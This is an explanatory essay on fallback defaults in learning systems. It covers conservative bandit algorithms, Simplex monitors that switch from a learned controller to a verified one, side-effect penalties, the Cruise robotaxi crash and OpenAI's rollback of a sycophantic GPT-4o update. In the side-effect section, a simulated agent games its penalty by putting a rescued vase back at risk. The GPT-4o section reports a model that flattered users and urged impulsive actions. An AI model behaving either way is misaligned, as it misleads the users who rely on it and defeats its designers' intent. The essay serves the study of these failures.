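In each round, the Conservative UCB algorithm first selects the option that looks best on an optimistic estimate. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of the total after trying that option. If that estimate still meets the requirement, the algorithm tries the option. Otherwise it plays the default.

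Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round. Each round of the default then adds 0.05 to the budget for experiments. An untested option might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45, so the algorithm plays the default nine times before its first experiment. Once the data show with confidence that an option earns at least 0.45, the algorithm can play it without using the budget.

This caution adds a loss that grows only slowly with time and is inversely proportional to α, so allowing Zonlex to lose 5% instead of 10% roughly doubles the added loss. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

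Rewards in this model can't be negative on average, so the worst option earns nothing on average. That suits a website, but if a single experiment could bankrupt Zonlex, nine rounds of savings wouldn't help. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter requirement, in which the expected reward must reach the (1 − α) share in every round, so the system can't save up for a bad experiment. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies the same requirement to the average reward across a network, so an action could meet it and still be bad for one member.

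Another criticism is that 10% is a lot to lose forever. As *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) notes, a requirement of this form permits losses that grow in proportion to time. Conservative UCB does better than required because it eventually finds the good options. In *Prudent-Banker*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) aim to keep the total loss relative to the default nearly constant, even if an adversary sets the rewards.

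An algorithm can't keep its loss constant relative to the default if the default always takes the same action and the algorithm must also do reasonably well against every other action. It would have to take the default action almost every time, and then it couldn't find out whether another action had become better. Hu and colleagues therefore require a default that gives every action some probability. A slightly random default is easier to improve on safely because following it also produces information about the alternatives.

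Hu and colleagues also deal with late feedback. If a bad experiment loses one unit per round and results arrive 50 rounds late, the system loses about 50 units before the first bad result arrives, a loss they call a "hidden debt". Their algorithm mostly follows the default at first. It doubles the learner's share of the decisions only when the results show that the default is worse by a wide margin, and it requires a wider margin when more results may be missing.

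Falling back can also stop a system from learning. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) considers systems that show people two options and record which one they prefer, as developers do when they collect data for reward models. If such a system falls back by showing the default twice, the recorded preference is random, so the system learns nothing just when it is most uncertain. The paper's algorithm instead shows the default next to an informative alternative. This meets the paper's requirement, which counts only the better of the two options. That seems reasonable if people can ignore the worse option, but less so if seeing it does harm.

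All of these bandit methods assume that the default is as good after an experiment as before it. This assumption can fail when actions change the state of the world. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that, in that case, returning to the default may not rebuild the budget immediately. For example, a delivery robot that has explored the far side of a building earns nothing until it drives back, and its usual route may not include a way back from there.

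### A simple controller in reserve

Control engineers have a method for making sure that the default still works when it is needed. Crenshaw (2008) describes the Simplex architecture, from Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Foo's slides on the paper summarize Sha's argument that reliability depends more on having a simple, reliable core than on having several different designs.

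A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. The simple controller doesn't have to do the same job as the complex one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it often just stops the system. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor also returns control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable.

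The monitor must switch before the system leaves the set of states from which the simple controller can recover. Suppose a car is heading toward a wall at 10 m/s and the simple controller brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 meters to stop. But the monitor checks only ten times a second, and between checks the complex controller could accelerate at 3 m/s². By the next check, the car could be a meter closer to the wall and moving at 10.3 m/s, and stopping would then take 10.6 meters. The monitor therefore has to switch if the wall is within about 11.6 meters.

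That distance is right only if the brakes work as expected. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car would hit the wall at about 7 m/s unless the monitor switched at 22 meters. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) have the system work out the recoverable region for current conditions while it runs and choose among several simple controllers. In their tests, this kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults and when the complex controller was a neural network trained by imitation.

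The complex controller has only as much freedom as engineers can certify. If they can prove only that the car will stop in time when an obstacle is at least 30 meters away, the monitor has to take over at 30 meters, even on a dry road where the car could stop in a shorter distance. Several variants try to reduce such unnecessary fallbacks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes one in which the simple controller passes some information to the complex one.

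Simplex can protect against a wrong target as well as noisy estimates, because the monitor checks where the system is heading and doesn't depend on the complex controller's objective. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the learned controller's authority as conditional on the monitor's checks. But engineers must specify in advance which states are unsafe and predict how the system moves between them. They can do this for a car approaching a wall, but they have no equation that predicts when a social media user will start to regret time spent scrolling.

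### Doing nothing as the default

Doing nothing seems like the most natural default, and researchers have used it to measure a system's side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives an agent its usual reward for a task, minus a penalty that grows with the difference between the current state of the world and a baseline state. The penalty is meant to make an agent crossing a room walk around a vase, even if its designer never mentioned vases, but the baseline is difficult to choose.

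An agent using the starting-state baseline compares the world to how it was at the beginning. In a small simulation of a sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would be an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt, even though this doesn't help with its task.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. In one simulation, a customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent gets a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent may receive a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. To stop the penalty, it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

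Krakovna and colleagues prefer a variant of the stepwise inaction baseline, which they take from Turner and colleagues. It compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it happens, and gains nothing by undoing it. In its simplest form, though, this baseline misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next comparison. By the time it breaks, doing nothing in the last step would not have saved it. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by comparing two predicted futures, one with the agent's latest action and one without it. In both, the agent does nothing from then on.

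Even then, the method works well only if doing nothing is fairly harmless. For an agent steering a car around a bend, doing nothing means driving off the road. Compared with that, scraping a parked car looks like a minor effect or even an improvement. Turner and colleagues also proposed another way to measure the difference between two states, based on how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals. This improves the comparison but doesn't make the baseline safer.

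### The Cruise robotaxi

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The pull-over was an automatic fallback. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software would either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software mistook the collision for a side impact. An analysis that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent found that a mapping error also contributed, because the software didn't recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane.

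Koopman (2024) reconstructed the timing in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it moved again. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. It stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact because the software detected a slipping wheel, not because it recognized that a woman was trapped. Without that detection, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

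The software detected the collision but chose the wrong fallback for the state the car was in. Pulling over makes sense after another car has clipped the side, but not with a person under the wheels. The rule was simple, but it relied on the software's perception to identify the type of collision, and the impact that made a fallback necessary also made perception harder. Koopman notes that the pedestrian was largely hidden from the car's laser sensors at the moment of impact.

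The car could also have waited before moving. A stationary taxi would have held up traffic for a while, but that is a minor problem compared with the risk of moving. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote staff and not moving until the software has located every nearby pedestrian. The car was trying to reach a stopped state that the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop, and the remaining risk need not be minimal.

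Staying stopped can also be wrong. Cruise's cars had already blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have encouraged a design that moved the car quickly. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary in this crash.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI switched ChatGPT back to an earlier version of GPT-4o because an update released on April 24 and 25 had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

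The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

None of OpenAI's measurements triggered a fallback. Its automated tests generally looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. A conservative bandit that used the same ratings as its reward would probably have kept the update too, since the new model was scoring higher than the default.

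Human judgment ultimately triggered the fallback. After two days of watching how people used the model, OpenAI concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the update for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Replacing the model for all of them couldn't take back advice that people had already acted on.

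The version OpenAI restored was a default only in the sense that it already existed. OpenAI had trained it with reward signals too, and like any pretrained or fine-tuned reference policy, it could have flaws. Its advantage was that a great many people had already used it, so OpenAI knew much more about its behavior than any test could show about a new model. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over concerns about behavior even when the trial results look good.
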